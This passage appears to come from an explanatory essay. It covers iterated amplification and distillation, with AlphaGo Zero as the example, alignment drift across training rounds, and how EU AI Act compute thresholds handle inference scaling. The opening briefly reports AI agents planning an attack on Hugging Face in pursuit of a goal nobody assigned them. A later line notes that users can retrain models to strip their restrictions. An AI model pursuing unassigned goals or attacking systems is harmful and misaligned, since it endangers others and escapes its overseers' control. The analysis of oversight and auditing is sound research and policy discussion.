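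OpenAI's agents did much of their planning for the Hugging Face attack in text. The attack is the clearest case of an unassigned goal in a large system, and it also didn't depend on a hidden search. People who look only for an objective in the weights could miss a goal that agents develop together while they work.

### When search moves into the weights

Arguments about the safest location depend on the search staying there. Christiano's 2017 post describes a training method that repeatedly moves the results of search into the network. It begins with a weak policy, A. In a step called capability amplification, a program runs A many times to get a better answer than A could give alone. Developers then train A to give the better answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved A. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network and the amplification is mainly tree search. For a question-answering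 system, amplification might mean splitting a question into parts and asking A about each one.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how far repeated amplification and distillation took AlphaGo Zero. After 36 hours it was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat it 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper also reports a longer run, with a larger network, that took 40 days and 29 million games. At 25,000 games per round, that is about 1,160 rounds.

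An auditor's report on the search code can go out of date even if the code does not change. Once developers train the network on the search's results, the network can learn to exploit the same error that the search did, and switching off the search no longer prevents this.

Christiano saw the same process as a reason for hope. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people want, and it's unclear where to get one, whereas amplification needs only a way to improve a policy while keeping it aligned. He thought letting an already aligned system think for longer might do this. If training also preserved that alignment, each new version could be more capable and still aligned.

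Commenters on the post doubted the training step in particular. A network can reproduce an aligned system's answers on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, so the step needs safeguards such as adversarial training or interpretability tools. One commenter expected these safeguards to slow development severely, and gave a 10% chance that a safe version could reach AGI within five times as long as an unrestricted system would take.

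Small failures could also accumulate. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 1,160 rounds would be about 31%. AlphaGo Zero's mistakes don't accumulate this way because every game ends with a real result. Another commenter pointed out that even a badly played game has a winner, whereas a system that consults copies of itself gets no comparable signal. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, adds that people judge a Go program on a single scale and often don't separate its ability from its alignment. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that repeated amplification can increase ability, but weak evidence that it can preserve a goal that is hard to define.

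Christiano also had doubts. He had once put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually produce harmless, state-of-the-art agents as high as 50%. But *Capability amplification*, posted under his name in 2019, calls amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. Other researchers later proposed combining amplification with separate oversight of the trained model. Developers adopted a related loop in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it checks only that answers are correct and does not require the model's intentions to stay the same.

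The experiments with AlphaGo Zero's raw network and with repeated sampling also showed that the transfer of search into the weights is incomplete. A network can learn a search's answers without learning its procedure. Search can also move out of the weights, as when Astra wrote its own planning programs for ARC-AGI-3. An auditor would therefore need to check again where the search happens after each round of training, rather than assume that it had moved into the weights.

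### Models and systems in European law

Lawmakers face the same choice between regulating the network and regulating the program around it. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the AI systems built from them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Providers of these models must give information to companies that plan to build them into their systems, according to a notice reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

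The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that a model can also qualify under other criteria in the Act. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the drafters of the safety rules said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned that the threshold might soon stop matching that aim.

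The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to those who only build systems, but the evaluations it requires must still take scaffolds into account. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must draw out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the model's expected use and what potential misusers could do. Examples include scaffolding, tools and extra computation at run time.

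Under this standard, a developer probably couldn't rely on a minimal harness if customers would use a much better one. Astra gained 37 points from a different harness, which shows how misleading such a test could be. The number of attempts matters too. The institute mentions evaluations that report success within five attempts. A model that solves a task 5% of the time would have about a 23% chance of succeeding within five attempts, but a 96% chance within 64. The provider also can't test a scaffold that somebody else builds after the model's release.

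In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the European, American and British measures attach no duties to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. The European Code of Practice does include inference in evaluations, but the amount of inference doesn't trigger the duty to carry them out. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Ansari lists the European threshold as still in force in September 2026. The American order, which required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, had been revoked, and Britain had only a developing, non-statutory code.

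### What inference does to a training threshold

Ord argues that this omission could undermine the whole approach. He suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference improves a model as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. He bases this on studies, including Jones's work on Hex, that put the figure between 0.5 and 1. Jones's own trade-off corresponds to about 0.85. This table applies the rule to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold:

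| Value of each tenfold increase in inference | Inference needed to match a 10²⁵ model | Equivalent training after 10,000 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times more | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.7 | 27 times more | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 10 times more | 10²⁸ FLOP |

On any of these figures, a model well below the threshold could perform like one above it. The main limit, as Ord acknowledges, is that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference. He doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more inference, though OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much as a smaller reasoning model without reaching a plateau. The formula also leaves out the evaluator. Ord says that inference helps most where people can verify the answer, so the same increase might help far more with a mathematical proof than with a business plan.

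Counting inference in the threshold would create a new difficulty, because a regulator can classify a model once, after training, but the amount of inference depends on how people use it. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Ignoring constant factors, training takes about 10²⁵ operations and one answer takes 10¹⁵. An answer with 100,000 times the usual inference takes 10²⁰, still only a hundred-thousandth of the training compute. A few very powerful searches might therefore add very little to a company's total compute.

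Ord considers a second threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. This would catch more of the relevant models, but he thinks it would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also recommends counting inference when measuring performance. It adds that distillation lets a smaller model inherit abilities from a larger one, so the smaller model's training compute may be a poor guide to its abilities.

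Relying on inference for ability reduces some risks. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stolen weights are also less useful to a thief who has to pay for that inference. These advantages disappear if the developer distils the search's results into the weights, because anyone who copies the weights then gets the added ability.

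Ord also worries that companies could use inference to train much stronger models in private. He says the European threshold requires oversight only once a model is deployed. That seems too strong, since according to the Commission's FAQ, providers must notify the Commission while still developing a model with systemic risk. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo which found that the Act covers systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would apply to inference. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

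Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference in deployed systems, and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed with Ansari on five, so the individual ratings are uncertain. None of the methods was adequate against a government determined to evade them. Users can also train a model further to remove its built-in restrictions. A cloud company could still refuse to run such a model or limit its computation, but it can't control a model running on somebody's own computer.
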